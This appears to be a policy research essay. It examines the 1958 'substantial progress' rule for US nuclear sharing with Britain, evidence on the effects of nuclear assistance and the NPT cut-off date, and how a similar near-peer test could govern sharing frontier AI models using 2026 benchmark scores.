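This suggests that a transfer helps a country most when it can use a design but could not yet have produced it. A rule that admits only such countries therefore selects recipients that will make good use of what they receive. That is an advantage if the sharer trusts them, but otherwise a serious drawback.

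The meaning of "necessary" also shifts as a partnership ages. When President George W. Bush sent Congress an extension of the agreement in 2004, he said it was in America's interest to help Britain in "maintaining a credible nuclear force". Maintaining a force is a different aim from improving a capability. Butler reported that Britain's weapons establishment called the agreement a "cornerstone of life". By then, American help made a large difference to what Britain could do, though nobody doubted that Britain was a nuclear power.

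### What happens when less advanced countries get help

The evidence is better for the other half of the rule, refusing countries that have no weapons. Kroenig studied 156 countries between 1945 and 2000. He recorded whether each had ever received "sensitive" nuclear assistance, meaning help designing or building weapons, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. He required at least two sources for every case and found twelve recipients, from China in 1958 to Libya and North Korea in 1997.

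Kroenig then used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a given factor multiplies the chance that a non-nuclear country acquires nuclear weapons in a particular year. He controlled for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade. Sensitive assistance was associated with a 711 per cent increase in the risk, so recipients were about eight times as likely to acquire weapons as similar countries without help.

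A government that badly wants a bomb is more likely both to seek help and to succeed, which could explain part of this result. Kroenig therefore reran the model on only the eighteen countries that had weapons programmes, and the increase fell to 338 per cent. Both figures are imprecise, since his standard errors imply a range from about twice the risk to twenty-eight times the risk for all countries, and from almost no increase to seventeen times the risk for those with programmes.

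Recipients also differed from other countries before they received any help. In Kroenig's data, recipients had a long-standing rival about three-quarters of the time, compared with about a quarter for other countries. When he compared recipients with countries similar in such respects, the estimate rose to nearly thirteen times the risk. This method cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as how determined a leader was to get the bomb.

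The bigger problem is the small number of cases. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in those years, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive assistance first. The result holds if any one of these three is left out, but it is no longer statistically significant if any two are. The case histories supply some of the missing evidence. In 1958 Israel had a national commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a plutonium plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design and let Israelis watch French tests, and by 1967 Israel had a bomb.

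Kroenig's results provide almost no evidence about the effects of helping near-peers. He defined sensitive assistance as help to a state without nuclear weapons, so Britain in 1958 is not among his twelve recipients. Including Britain would not have helped, because he measured whether a country got its first weapon, and Britain already had nuclear weapons. His finding supports keeping bomb designs from beginners, but it can't show that giving them to an established nuclear power is safe.

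He also found that countries that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity were about thirty-one times as likely to acquire weapons as similar countries without that capacity. A country's own industry therefore mattered even more than foreign help, which suggests that refusing to help an advanced country, such as a near-peer, often will not stop it from acquiring weapons.

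Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argued that even much milder help, such as training scientists or supplying reactors, makes countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually get them. In related work, he assembled data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof."

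In Kroenig's data, by contrast, countries that had received help with a reactor were less likely to acquire weapons in every version of his model, though the link was statistically significant in only some. He suggested that the Non-Proliferation Treaty might explain this, because countries may give up the chance of a bomb in exchange for civilian help. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied directly to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence*. At a discussion reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2010), Kroenig maintained that help with an ordinary power reactor was less of a threat than sensitive assistance. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* later defended the sceptical view as well.

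Kroenig and Fuhrmann may disagree partly because they counted different things, since Kroenig recorded only whether a country had ever received help with a reactor. Their dispute matters mainly for the provisions of the 1958 law that do not require substantial progress. If Fuhrmann is right, Congress was too relaxed about civil reactors and submarine fuel. But most of the countries he studied had no nuclear weapons either, so his work also provides little evidence about near-peers.

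### What an ally can offer, and what it can save

The exchanges of August and September 1958 support the claim that Britain had something to give, even though it received more. Under the two governments' agreement, if one country uses the other's secrets to make an invention, it must also hand over the patent rights in the other's territory and let the other government use the invention elsewhere without paying royalties. This gives the country sharing its secrets little in return unless the recipient can make such inventions.

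An ally can also offer other things in exchange. In December 1962 Macmillan told Kennedy that Eisenhower had wanted something in return when Britain arranged to buy Skybolt, an American missile launched from aircraft. According to the National Security Archive's transcript, this was a submarine base at Holy Loch in Scotland. Britain needed a suitable harbour to provide the base, and an ally with no nuclear programme might have had an equally good one. The wish for a fair trade therefore does not by itself justify sharing only with states that are already capable.

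The British were certainly concerned about the cost of repeating work. Holmes argues that Britain sought quick access to American technology partly to avoid paying for the research alone. Macmillan gave Kennedy the example of Blue Streak, a British missile that had cost about £60 million. His government had given it up, partly because Britain was too small and crowded to hide it, and had turned to Skybolt, an American missile. By the time he told Kennedy this, Skybolt was in trouble too. Britain had avoided some duplicate work, but its plans now depended on a project it did not control.

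The best reason for asking about progress is probably that it is evidence of what a country will do without help. A country with laboratories, factories and a test site has shown that it will probably do the work anyway, so refusing to help is more likely to cause expense and delay than to prevent a bomb. France went ahead with its enrichment plant at Pierrelatte after McCone declined to promise it uranium. Avoiding duplication would by itself be an even better reason to help beginners, since they have all the work ahead of them, but they may never do that work without help.

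Duplicating another state's work has some value. British designers had ideas worth trading in 1958 because they had spent years working alone. An ally that avoids all duplicate work may have little to offer in return.

### Skill and secrecy

A country can have technical skill without having good security. Klaus Fuchs learned the secrets he gave away because he was a good enough physicist to work at Los Alamos. A country with its own weapons programme has a motive to protect what it knows, and it has had to set up guarded sites and rules for handling secret papers. But it also has more people who understand the secrets, and any of those people could pass them on.

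The Act treats the two qualities separately. When an American contractor's employee needs access to Restricted Data, officials must first investigate the person's "character, associations, and loyalty". The law on sharing with allies sets the substantial progress condition and also requires the president to judge the security risk. In August 1958, after Eisenhower had approved the agreement with Britain, officials asked him for a further finding on risk before the first exchange of weapon designs, according to the U.S. State Department's *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower*.

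Britain also had to work on its security separately. Holmes describes how its government tried to keep communists out of the civil service, partly to convince the Americans that their secrets would be safe. This vetting did not make British bombs more powerful, and a successful test in the Pacific could not show whether the vetting worked. The agreement forbids either country to let its security standards fall below those in force when the agreement began, which would be unnecessary if technically skilled countries were always careful with secrets.

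A capable recipient can also give secrets away on purpose. The Soviet Union helped China with enrichment and plutonium plants between 1958 and 1960. In the 1980s China, which by then had its own bomb, supplied Pakistan with highly enriched uranium and a weapon design. Pakistan in turn became the source of technology for Iran, Libya and North Korea, largely through the scientist A. Q. Khan. Kroenig regards those transfers as state policy. According to the Carnegie Endowment's report of the 2010 discussion, David Albright, an analyst of nuclear smuggling, thought that someone senior had approved the help to North Korea but not the help to Libya or most of the help to Iran. Pakistan's skill at making weapons did not keep its secrets safe, whether the state chose to spread them, as Kroenig believes, or failed to control one of its own scientists in the cases Albright thought were unapproved.

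### The allies left out

Dulles had warned Eisenhower before the October 1957 talks that other allies already felt left out, and a special arrangement for Britain risked making this worse. At the final meeting on 25 October, Macmillan proposed that ambassadors explain the talks to allied governments, and Eisenhower wanted them to stress that closer cooperation would serve all the allies. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, White House, Washington, October 25, 1957*, Dulles planned to speak to the NATO ambassadors that evening at a dinner for Spaak. If Spaak found this reassuring, it may help explain why he still expected equal treatment for France in 1959.

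Macmillan gave Kennedy another answer in 1962, saying that the main allies understood the relationship between Britain and America as "a kind of founder company". This justification rests on history rather than capability, so France could never satisfy it by building laboratories and factories. An ally that heard it could reasonably conclude that the substantial progress condition was meant for Britain alone.

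Refusing everyone would have avoided the charge of favouritism, but that policy had already worked against the United States under the 1946 Act. Britain built its bomb anyway, without American help, and did not share most of what it learned. Macmillan recalled that many people, including some Americans, thought the Act had treated Britain harshly. British officials later told the historian John Baylis that a good number of American scientists, defence officials and politicians had agreed with Eisenhower that the Act was a mistake, and had worked with the British to change it.

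American policy had moved in this direction before the 1954 Act. In a statement printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs*, the National Security Council called for telling "selected allied governments" more about atomic energy, as far as security allowed. Planners at the time expected heavy leaks to the Soviet Union, so they must have thought that telling allies nothing would also do harm.

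Once the United States had decided to share with only some allies, a published condition had a diplomatic advantage over a private choice. McCone could tell the French in 1960 that they had not made enough progress, which was easier to hear than that the United States did not trust de Gaulle. But this also gave the French a reason to keep building. A published condition has this advantage only if the ally believes it is real. Critics in the Senate debate had already objected that, without a better definition, officials might later be too loose in deciding who had met the condition.

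## What a capability threshold rewards

An ally refused under a published condition knows what it would have to build to qualify, and so has a reason to build it. How much this matters depends on what the ally would have done anyway.

### A simple model

The following model is the author's illustration, and its numbers are invented. A state gains B from having a capability, for example in security or prestige. It pays C to reach the threshold. Once there, it has a probability p of receiving help worth V, which is the prize. The state builds if

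B + pV > C

Suppose that C is 10, V is 8 and p is 0.5, so the chance of help is worth 4. A state with B = 12 builds whether or not anyone offers help. A state with B = 7 would not build without the offer, but the chance of help raises its total to 11, so it builds. A state with B = 4 reaches only 8 and does not build. The rule changes the behaviour only of states whose B lies between 6 and 10.

Now suppose the sharer raises the threshold, so that C is 14. The state with B = 7 no longer tries to reach it. The state with B = 12 still does, since its total is 16, but only because of the prize. A higher threshold does not make a first bomb more expensive, however. If a first bomb still costs 10, the state with B = 12 will build one anyway and then decide whether to spend another 4 in the hope of getting help. In this example, it would exactly break even on that extra spending. So a high threshold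 can discourage states that want the prize, but it cannot stop a state that wants the bomb for its own sake.

The sharer could also pay a reward, G, to states that do not build. A state that builds gives up this reward, so it builds only if B + pV > C + G. With C back at 10, a reward of 4 exactly offsets the prize. The state with B = 7 stays out, while the state with B = 12 builds unless the reward is at least 6. The reward is expensive because the state with B = 4 also collects it, even though it would not have built anyway.

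### Five incentives

The formula gives states a reason to cross the line. Four more incentives appear once p depends on what the sharer believes and decides.

- A candidate wants to display its capability. If a public test raises p from 0.5 to 0.75, the test is worth 2 to the candidate, on top of anything its designers learn.
- It may also want to exaggerate. A state that has not reached the line could save most of the cost and try to pass as one that has. A one-in-four chance of success is worth 2, less whatever trust it loses if the sharer finds out.
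- It wants certification, preferably before it spends the money. The state with B = 7 expects a net gain of 1 if it builds without knowing the sharer's answer. If it could ask first, it would build only after a yes, gaining 5 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2.5.
- The sharer wants to move the line. Before an ally has built anything, a sharer that wants fewer nuclear powers prefers a high threshold. Once the ally has built its bomb, there is nothing left to deter, and the sharer may prefer to lower the threshold and cooperate. An ally that expects this will not take a strict threshold at face value.

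### Why Britain built its bombs

Britain decided to build a hydrogen bomb four years before Congress wrote the substantial progress condition, so the condition cannot have caused the programme. But Britain had wanted American help since 1946, and the hope of getting it could have motivated the programme even though nobody had yet promised it.

British ministers approved the atomic bomb on 8 January 1947, a week after the McMahon Act took effect, when American help looked least likely. The UK Government's *What's the context* (2022) describes the decision as "not just a question of prestige or in hope of securing American cooperation", which implies that the hope of cooperation played some part. Nuclear research seemed vital for defence and industrial recovery. But ministers knew that the country could not afford the programme, and those in charge of spending were not at the meeting. A government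 in desperate financial trouble is unlikely to have spent so much on the hope of American cooperation alone, so for Britain B was probably greater than C.

The failed bargain of 1949 is the best evidence that a reward could have changed British plans. The British proposed to limit their programme in return for American bombs, but the talks collapsed before anyone found out how large a reward would have been enough.

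Some people in London hoped that the first British test, in October 1952, would persuade the Americans to cooperate. According to an opinion article in the UK Defence Journal, the American hydrogen bomb test a month later ended those hopes. It had in effect raised the level of capability Britain needed to reach, though no one in Washington had decided to raise it. Sir Leonard Owen, an engineer on the British programme, called the McMahon Act "probably one of the best things that happened" because it had made the British think for themselves.

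Historians disagree about why Britain then developed the hydrogen bomb. Dombey and Grove argued in the London Review of Books that Britain's aims were political from the start, namely prestige and a special nuclear relationship with the United States. They quoted Churchill's warning that Britain could not keep its influence as a world power without the latest nuclear weapons. They also noted that the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, wanted as much influence as possible over how the hydrogen bomb was used.

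Robert Norris, a nuclear weapons analyst, put more weight on fear of American recklessness. In *Questions on the British H-Bomb* (1992), he wrote that the weapon probably appeared to be the "next logical step" for an aspiring, medium-sized world power, and that many in Britain felt it could restrain American policy, which worried them more than Soviet aggression did. A British Academy chronology supports him. On 1 June 1954 the Chiefs of Staff warned Churchill that the United States might start a "forestalling" war against the Soviet Union. They claimed that a Britain with its own hydrogen bomb could be "on terms with the United States and Russia". A committee of senior ministers authorised the bomb on 16 June.

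In the model, influence and American help are separate gains. Any stronger voice in Washington that the bomb gave Britain is part of B, because it would not depend on the Americans sharing designs. Only the hope of receiving designs, parts or material belongs in pV. The remarks that Dombey and Grove quoted are about influence, so they are weak evidence that Britain wanted nuclear help. But the two aims overlapped. The head of the navy, Sir Rhoderick McGrigor, wanted Britain to be able to claim membership of the "Allied H-Club", and a member might reasonably expect the others to share what they knew.

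Other accounts give cooperation a smaller role or mix it with other motives. According to Canterbury Christ Church University, historians usually stress Churchill's concern with national prestige, and several of his ministers objected to a weapon they saw as genocidal. The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* uses the French writer Raymond Aron's phrase "certificate of grandeur" to describe what Britain wanted, but adds that the bomb was also insurance in case the Americans stopped protecting western Europe. The journal article *Britain and the H-bomb, 1955–1958* discusses Henry Kissinger's complaint that Britain was duplicating the American programme at needless cost. It finds the complaint persuasive from the alliance's point of view, but concludes that only a much more "exclusively national" point of view can explain what Britain did.

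On this evidence, the hope of American help was probably a real but secondary reason in 1954. It influenced Britain's actions more once the programme was under way. Macmillan told ministers on 29 May 1958, a month after the successful Grapple Y test, that it was "absolutely vital" to complete the series in September. He had a military reason, since Aldermaston still had to prove a new kind of warhead, but Congress was also about to vote on the new law, and Britain would soon have to show what it could offer.

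### How much the prize was worth

Britain gained a lot from having a two-stage design to show the Americans. Dombey and Grove thought that without one, Britain would have received only fission designs and would have had to develop its own warhead for the Polaris missile. They judged that the government would then probably have cancelled Polaris in the financial crisis of March 1965. This is speculation, but it fits the price difference between British and American designs.

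Help also came with restrictions that reduced its value. The British Academy study calls cooperation with the United States "always far the greater prize for us" compared with cooperation with France, but adds that it brought constraints. In a later letter to the London Review of Books, Dombey and Grove gave two examples. In the early 1970s Prime Minister Edward Heath was keen to work with France on nuclear weapons, until his defence secretary persuaded him that Britain could not easily disclose what it had learned from the Americans. Earlier, when Britain wanted to build a civil enrichment plant with West Germany and the Netherlands, the United States claimed that the British centrifuges contained American information from the 1955 civil agreement. The British components differed substantially from the original American ones, and Britain successfully resisted the claim.

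If such restrictions cut V from 8 to 5 in the model, the state with B = 7 reaches only 9.5 and no longer builds. But a state deciding whether to cross the threshold may not foresee the restrictions. In 1954 British ministers could hardly have known how far American help would limit their dealings with France twenty years later.

### The French decision

France had also decided in principle to build a plutonium bomb and test it in 1960 before the amendments became law. Prime Minister Félix Gaillard made that decision at the beginning of 1958, according to *The Major Decisions That Led to the French Nuclear Tests*. On 22 July, twenty days after Eisenhower signed the amendments, the French government set the test for the first quarter of 1960. The new law might have influenced that date, but Gaillard had already chosen the year.

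Gaillard may have hoped for American help, since Eisenhower had spoken publicly the previous October of cooperation with friendly countries. But Gaillard could not have been trying to meet a condition that Congress had not yet written. If the condition affected France, it affected the kind of test France wanted, as the CIA believed in 1959, rather than its decision to have a bomb.

Neither Britain nor France, then, looks like the state with B = 7. Their cases don't prove the condition was harmless, because both countries wanted the bomb badly, and the states most likely to respond to a prize are those for which the bomb is barely worth building.

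### Display, exaggeration and certification

Britain made a public display of its capability. Norris thought it significant that the government kept reporters away from the first Grapple test, perhaps for fear that it would fail, but invited them to the second. The device in the second test, Orange Herald, had a less novel design and was more likely to work. All but one of the reporters wrote their stories after an army officer's briefing and before the explosion. A government that wants to impress an audience has good reason to show its most reliable device instead of its most advanced one, so a public display is poor evidence of progress.

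Fear of a test ban added to the pressure. Penney later explained that Britain needed a "fall-back position", which Orange Herald provided, in case a moratorium began before the first hydrogen bomb tests had proved successful or definitive. A country facing a deadline will put effort into having something to show by then, even if it would otherwise have worked on something better.

Britain also exaggerated, but American measurements of the tests probably kept Washington from being fooled. Measurement is the obvious remedy for bluffing. If it leaves a bluff with a one-in-twenty chance of winning a prize worth 8, the bluff's expected value is only 0.4. Trained staff and the variety of a country's designs are harder to measure from a distance than explosions, so a sharer that cares about them has to inspect them on site.

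France openly sought certification when its officials questioned McCone in April 1960. According to the U.S. State Department, it had already spent "very sizeable" sums on its enrichment plant. The largest sums were still to come, so an answer would have been useful. If anything, McCone's hint about uranium was a reason to delay the plant. France went ahead, which again suggests that it wanted a nuclear force for its own sake.

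Governments can also value official recognition even if no help follows. The preamble to the Mutual Defence Agreement gave Britain such recognition, and Kennedy gave France some of the same recognition in 1963 without giving it any designs. These governments partly wanted prestige, so a sharer that announces who has qualified increases B as well as pV.

### Moving the line

American officials behaved much as the model predicts. The Joint Committee insisted on its strict definition before France had tested a bomb, and Kennedy took a more generous view afterward. France had made real progress in the meantime, so a looser standard only partly explains the shift.

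Help may eventually have reached France outside the law. In a November 1992 letter to the London Review of Books, Denis MacShane summarised an account from the memoirs of the former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing. Kissinger visited Giscard in 1974, soon after Giscard took office, and asked whether he wanted to continue the two countries' special nuclear relations. Giscard had no idea what he meant. His military staff then told him that French experts regularly went to America for negative guidance on their research. Giscard wrote that this had gone on for several years and was invaluable.

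The memoirs give no sources, and American papers from 1973 to 1975 suggest that France had asked for such advice but received little. Giscard may have confused help on missiles with help on warheads, or remembered later exchanges as earlier ones. But if he was even roughly right, France got some of what McCone had refused it by continuing to ask, and any government that found out would have had less reason to believe that the next refusal was final.

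The United States offered little to allies that chose not to build nuclear weapons. According to *Mutual Defense and NATO*, its agreements with them were more restricted than its agreement with Britain. It supplied some allies with complete hydrogen bombs that stayed under American control. These arrangements helped countries without their own weapons, but they did not reward abstaining, because a country could build a bomb and still keep the arrangements. British bombers in Germany carried American hydrogen bombs, and France signed its training agreement after four nuclear tests. In the model, G was close to zero.

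### The cut-off date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

US Congress' *Public Law 85-479* (1958) sets no deadline for making substantial progress, so an ally can qualify in any year. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, by contrast, defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Any other country must join as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since.

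The treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help any other country make nuclear weapons. In Article II, as quoted by the Nautilus Institute, each non-nuclear-weapon state also undertakes "not to seek or receive any assistance in the manufacture of nuclear weapons". Under the treaty, therefore, p is zero for a latecomer, and the state with B = 7 stays out because 7 is less than 10.

The treaty's members also promise to cooperate on peaceful nuclear energy. Unlike the benefits of the American agreements of 1959, this reward depends, at least on paper, on not building a bomb. It is unlikely to be enough for a state that badly wants one. India, which never joined, tested its first nuclear device in 1974.

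A past date has two advantages over a standard of capability. Nobody could rush to meet the treaty's date, because it had passed eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature. A future date would have encouraged the kind of rush that a possible test ban had caused in Britain. The treaty's date is also hard to change, because any amendment needs a majority of all the members, including every nuclear-weapon state among them, whereas the Joint Committee could have changed its definition of substantial progress by writing another report.

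The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date does not remove every reward for developing nuclear weapons later. The treaty binds only its members, and China had not joined when it helped Pakistan in the 1980s. Members can also reward a latecomer in ways the treaty does not cover. In 2008 the United States opened civil nuclear trade with India, which had tested weapons twice and still had not joined.

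The main objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date is that it is unfair. China qualified by testing in October 1964, a little over two years before the cut-off. India could probably have built a bomb in the 1960s but held back, and it received the same status as a country with no nuclear industry. Indian governments have long called the treaty discriminatory for this reason. The treaty permanently rewards countries that built weapons early and gives those that held back some reason to regret it.

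This objection is sound, but any fix would bring back the original problem. If a country could earn the status by building a bomb, the treaty would encourage countries to build one. The negotiators instead addressed the unfairness through Article VI, which commits all members to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith. The five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons, so many other members regard that commitment as unfulfilled.

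### Whether the Mutual Defence Agreement fits the treaty

Britain and the United States continued to exchange weapon information after the treaty came into force in 1970. Butler reported in 2004 that the legality of these exchanges was increasingly controversial, although both governments insisted they were complying. Campaigners circulated the text of the agreement to treaty members at a meeting in New York that year. The British government had declined to give them an official version of the current text or allow time for a parliamentary debate.

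The governments have a strong case under Article I of the treaty. That article forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and the Mutual Defence Agreement also rules out such transfers. Article I also forbids helping non-nuclear-weapon states make nuclear weapons, but Britain is not one of those states. The treaty therefore lets the United States help a country make weapons if that country had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1967, but not if it first did so later.

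The agreement lets the United States supply non-nuclear parts and nuclear material for British weapons. Because the treaty does not define a nuclear weapon, a critic could argue that supplying enough of these would amount to transferring a weapon indirectly. But the governments probably have the stronger argument as long as Britain makes and assembles its own warheads.

Critics have a better argument under Article VI. They say two countries cannot be negotiating in good faith to give up their weapons while repeatedly extending an agreement to improve them. The governments can answer that Article VI requires them to negotiate but does not govern what they do with their weapons in the meantime. That is a fair reading of the text, though it becomes less convincing the longer the exchanges continue without any negotiations.

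## Who would count as a near-peer in AI

The Non-Proliferation Treaty can use a cut-off date because a nuclear explosion happens on a particular day. No event in AI shows as clearly that a country has reached a given level of capability. A government that wanted to share AI only with near-peers would have to decide what the rule covers and how to measure whether a candidate is close enough.

### What a developer could share

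A developer or its government could share at least six things, each with a rough counterpart in the nuclear case.

| Item | What the recipient can do with it | Closest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model, copy it and adapt it | A complete weapon |
| Training methods | Build similar models and improve on them | Weapon design and fabrication information |
| Chips | Train and run its own models | Nuclear material and the plants that make it |
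| Evaluation results | Learn what a model can do, including its dangers | Information for planning and for assessing enemies |
| Safety techniques | Make a model easier to control or harder to misuse | Information on preventing accidental explosions |
| Hosted access | Use a model that stays on its owner's computers | American bombs on allied soil under American control |

Training methods are the closest AI equivalent to weapon design information. They cover how engineers prepare the data, design the model and train it in stages, so they help a recipient build its next model as well as the current one. These methods produce a model's weights, which reveal something about its structure but not what data went into it or why its designers made their choices.

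That makes weights more like a finished bomb than a design. Even Britain had to build its own bombs from the designs it received. A country that received weights could skip that work, so an agreement to share them would go further than the 1958 amendments did. The comparison is imperfect because weights, unlike a bomb, can be copied and retrained for other tasks.

Hosted access leaves the owner with the most control, since the owner can watch how the recipient uses the model and cut off the service. Some businesses worry about losing access to closed AI, and Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, describes the French company Mistral pitching its product to them. Large 4 is an open-weight model, meaning that Mistral publishes the weights, so a customer who downloads them can keep using the model whatever Mistral later decides.

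Countries can sometimes share safety techniques even with rivals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

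AI safety work is often harder to separate from capability. One common method is to train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it better behaved but also more useful. Evaluation results can be sensitive too, because a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may reveal what the testers know about such weapons. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could most safely work together on shared protocols and on ways to verify that others are keeping an agreement.

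### Scores, months and self-sufficiency

The simplest measure of closeness is the gap in test scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024 the best model's score has risen by about 14 points a year. On that trend, a four-month lag equals a gap of 14 × 4/12, or about 5 points.

This conversion is only approximate. In 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. One likely reason for the mismatch is that scores jump with each release. A trailing developer may match a model from four months ago just as the leader releases something much better. A four-month limit and a 5-point limit could therefore admit different developers.

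A lag in months is easier to explain to politicians, but analysts can calculate it in several ways, because a trailing model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three methods. An analyst can count from the leading model that scored just above the trailing one, which understates the lag, or from the one that scored just below, which overstates it. The third method, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit smooth lines to the scores and compare the lines.

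The choice of how to measure a developer's lag is technical, and few ministers would hear about it, but it can decide whether the developer qualifies. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it scored 157.3 on the Epoch index. Of the record-setting models, the nearest above it was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months earlier, and the nearest below it was GPT-5.3 Codex, released 5.3 months earlier. Epoch's trend line for the leading models passed 157.3 just over five months before Kimi K3 appeared. Moonshot would therefore meet a five-month limit if the lag were measured from GPT-5.4 Pro, but not if it were measured from GPT-5.3 Codex or the trend line.

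Self-sufficiency is the measure closest to the Joint Committee's 1958 definition, which covered laboratories, factories, a test site and trained staff. Under an AI version, a country would need the chips, data centres and staff to train a frontier model without help. Its developers might also need a record of improving their models, much as the committee wanted a variety of weapons.

Hardly any country could pass this test if self-sufficiency meant making everything at home. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies worldwide. Even the United States would fail, because American firms design the leading chips but a Taiwanese company makes most of them, using Dutch machines. A more useful question is what a country could still train if its foreign suppliers stopped selling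 to it. Its existing chips would keep working, so even a dependent country might manage for a few years.

Mistral is partly self-sufficient. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that it trained Large 4 from scratch in its own European data centres, but on 3,800 Nvidia processors. China has talented developers, but 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says the United States has roughly sixteen times China's computing power and argues that Chinese developers could not keep up without American help.

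Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake China's resources for self-sufficiency. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn that power into AI. DeepSeek, one of its best-known developers, had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. A sound near-peer test would count working chips and people who have trained large models, rather than power stations and graduates.

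None of these measures establishes where the threshold should be. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could comfortably slow down, and nobody gave her a clear answer. A government deciding how close a partner must be before sharing AI with it would have the same difficulty. Congress largely avoided this problem in 1958 because it had Britain in mind and chose wording that Britain would meet. A government could do the same with AI by choosing its partners first and then setting a threshold they meet, but other allies would probably notice that the rule had been written this way.

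### American, Chinese and European developers compared

Epoch AI's table, based on data from 1 September 2026, lists scores for American, Chinese and French models on one version of one index. The rows below show the highest-scoring American and Chinese models and Mistral's best. The last two columns were calculated by simple arithmetic.

| Model | Developer | Score | 90 per cent range | Points behind Fable 5 | Months at 14 points a year |
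|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, United States | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral, France | 142.5 | 139.7–145.3 | 20.0 | 17 |

A rule that admitted anyone within 5 points would exclude Moonshot by less than a fifth of a point. Each score could easily be off by two or three points, so the scores are too imprecise to settle Moonshot's case. Mistral is far enough outside the limit that the rule would clearly exclude it.

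The comparison is a little unfair to Mistral because it uses Medium 3.5, which came out in April, and the company launched the much bigger Large 4 in October. A different index, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, covers the newer model. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5. By October, it had given Large 4 a score of 38, according to *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026). Large 4 was the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China, but it trailed open-weight models from four Chinese developers, which scored between 39 and 46. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

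On 27 October the company released a new version of its index, in which 60 per cent of the tests are private or have secret answers. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026) reports that twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. Mistral Large 4 fell from 38 to 25, so the gap between it and Opus 5.5 grew from 20 points to 33, although neither model had changed.

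A month later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, apparently on the new version. The gap between the leading American and Chinese models varies a lot with the month and the index, but each time the best Chinese models rank behind the American ones and ahead of Mistral.

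A test of capability alone would therefore admit a rival before an ally. Any threshold low enough for Mistral would also let in Moonshot and several other Chinese developers. For the United States, that would mean helping the competitors most able to overtake it. It could also be dangerous for everyone. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors pose particular dangers.

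Congress would have had the same problem in 1958 if it had required only substantial progress. The Soviet Union met that condition at least as well as Britain did, but the mutual defence condition ruled it out. An AI rule would need a similar condition in addition to a near-peer test.

A 5-point limit combined with an alliance condition would exclude almost everyone, including the Chinese developers as rivals and Mistral because of its scores. A government could widen the limit to 20 points, which would allow a lag of roughly a year and a half. Britain was further behind when it qualified, by three or four years in hydrogen bombs, but AI changes more in that time. Epoch AI counted thirteen models that each set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026.

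### Hard cases

Some countries have strong evaluators but no frontier developer. Belfield lists Singapore, Japan, Canada and Australia among the members of an international network of government institutes that test AI models, and none of them has a developer near the top of the Epoch index. They are like a country that can analyse fallout from other countries' bombs but has never built its own. They fail on scores and months, and also on self-sufficiency unless they have large data centres.

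That need not matter much, because evaluators can do most of their work without training methods or their own copy of the weights. Under the 1958 law, they would fit best among the allies that received information for training personnel and planning without having made substantial progress. Some tests do require access to the weights, such as retraining a model to ignore its safeguards and seeing what it then does. The owner could let foreign evaluators run such tests on its own premises.

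Google DeepMind raises a different problem because it has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Epoch AI's table lists its country as both the United States and the United Kingdom. But Epoch also reports that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, even though Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score for a few weeks in late 2025. If that model counted as British, Britain would have led all other countries during those weeks.

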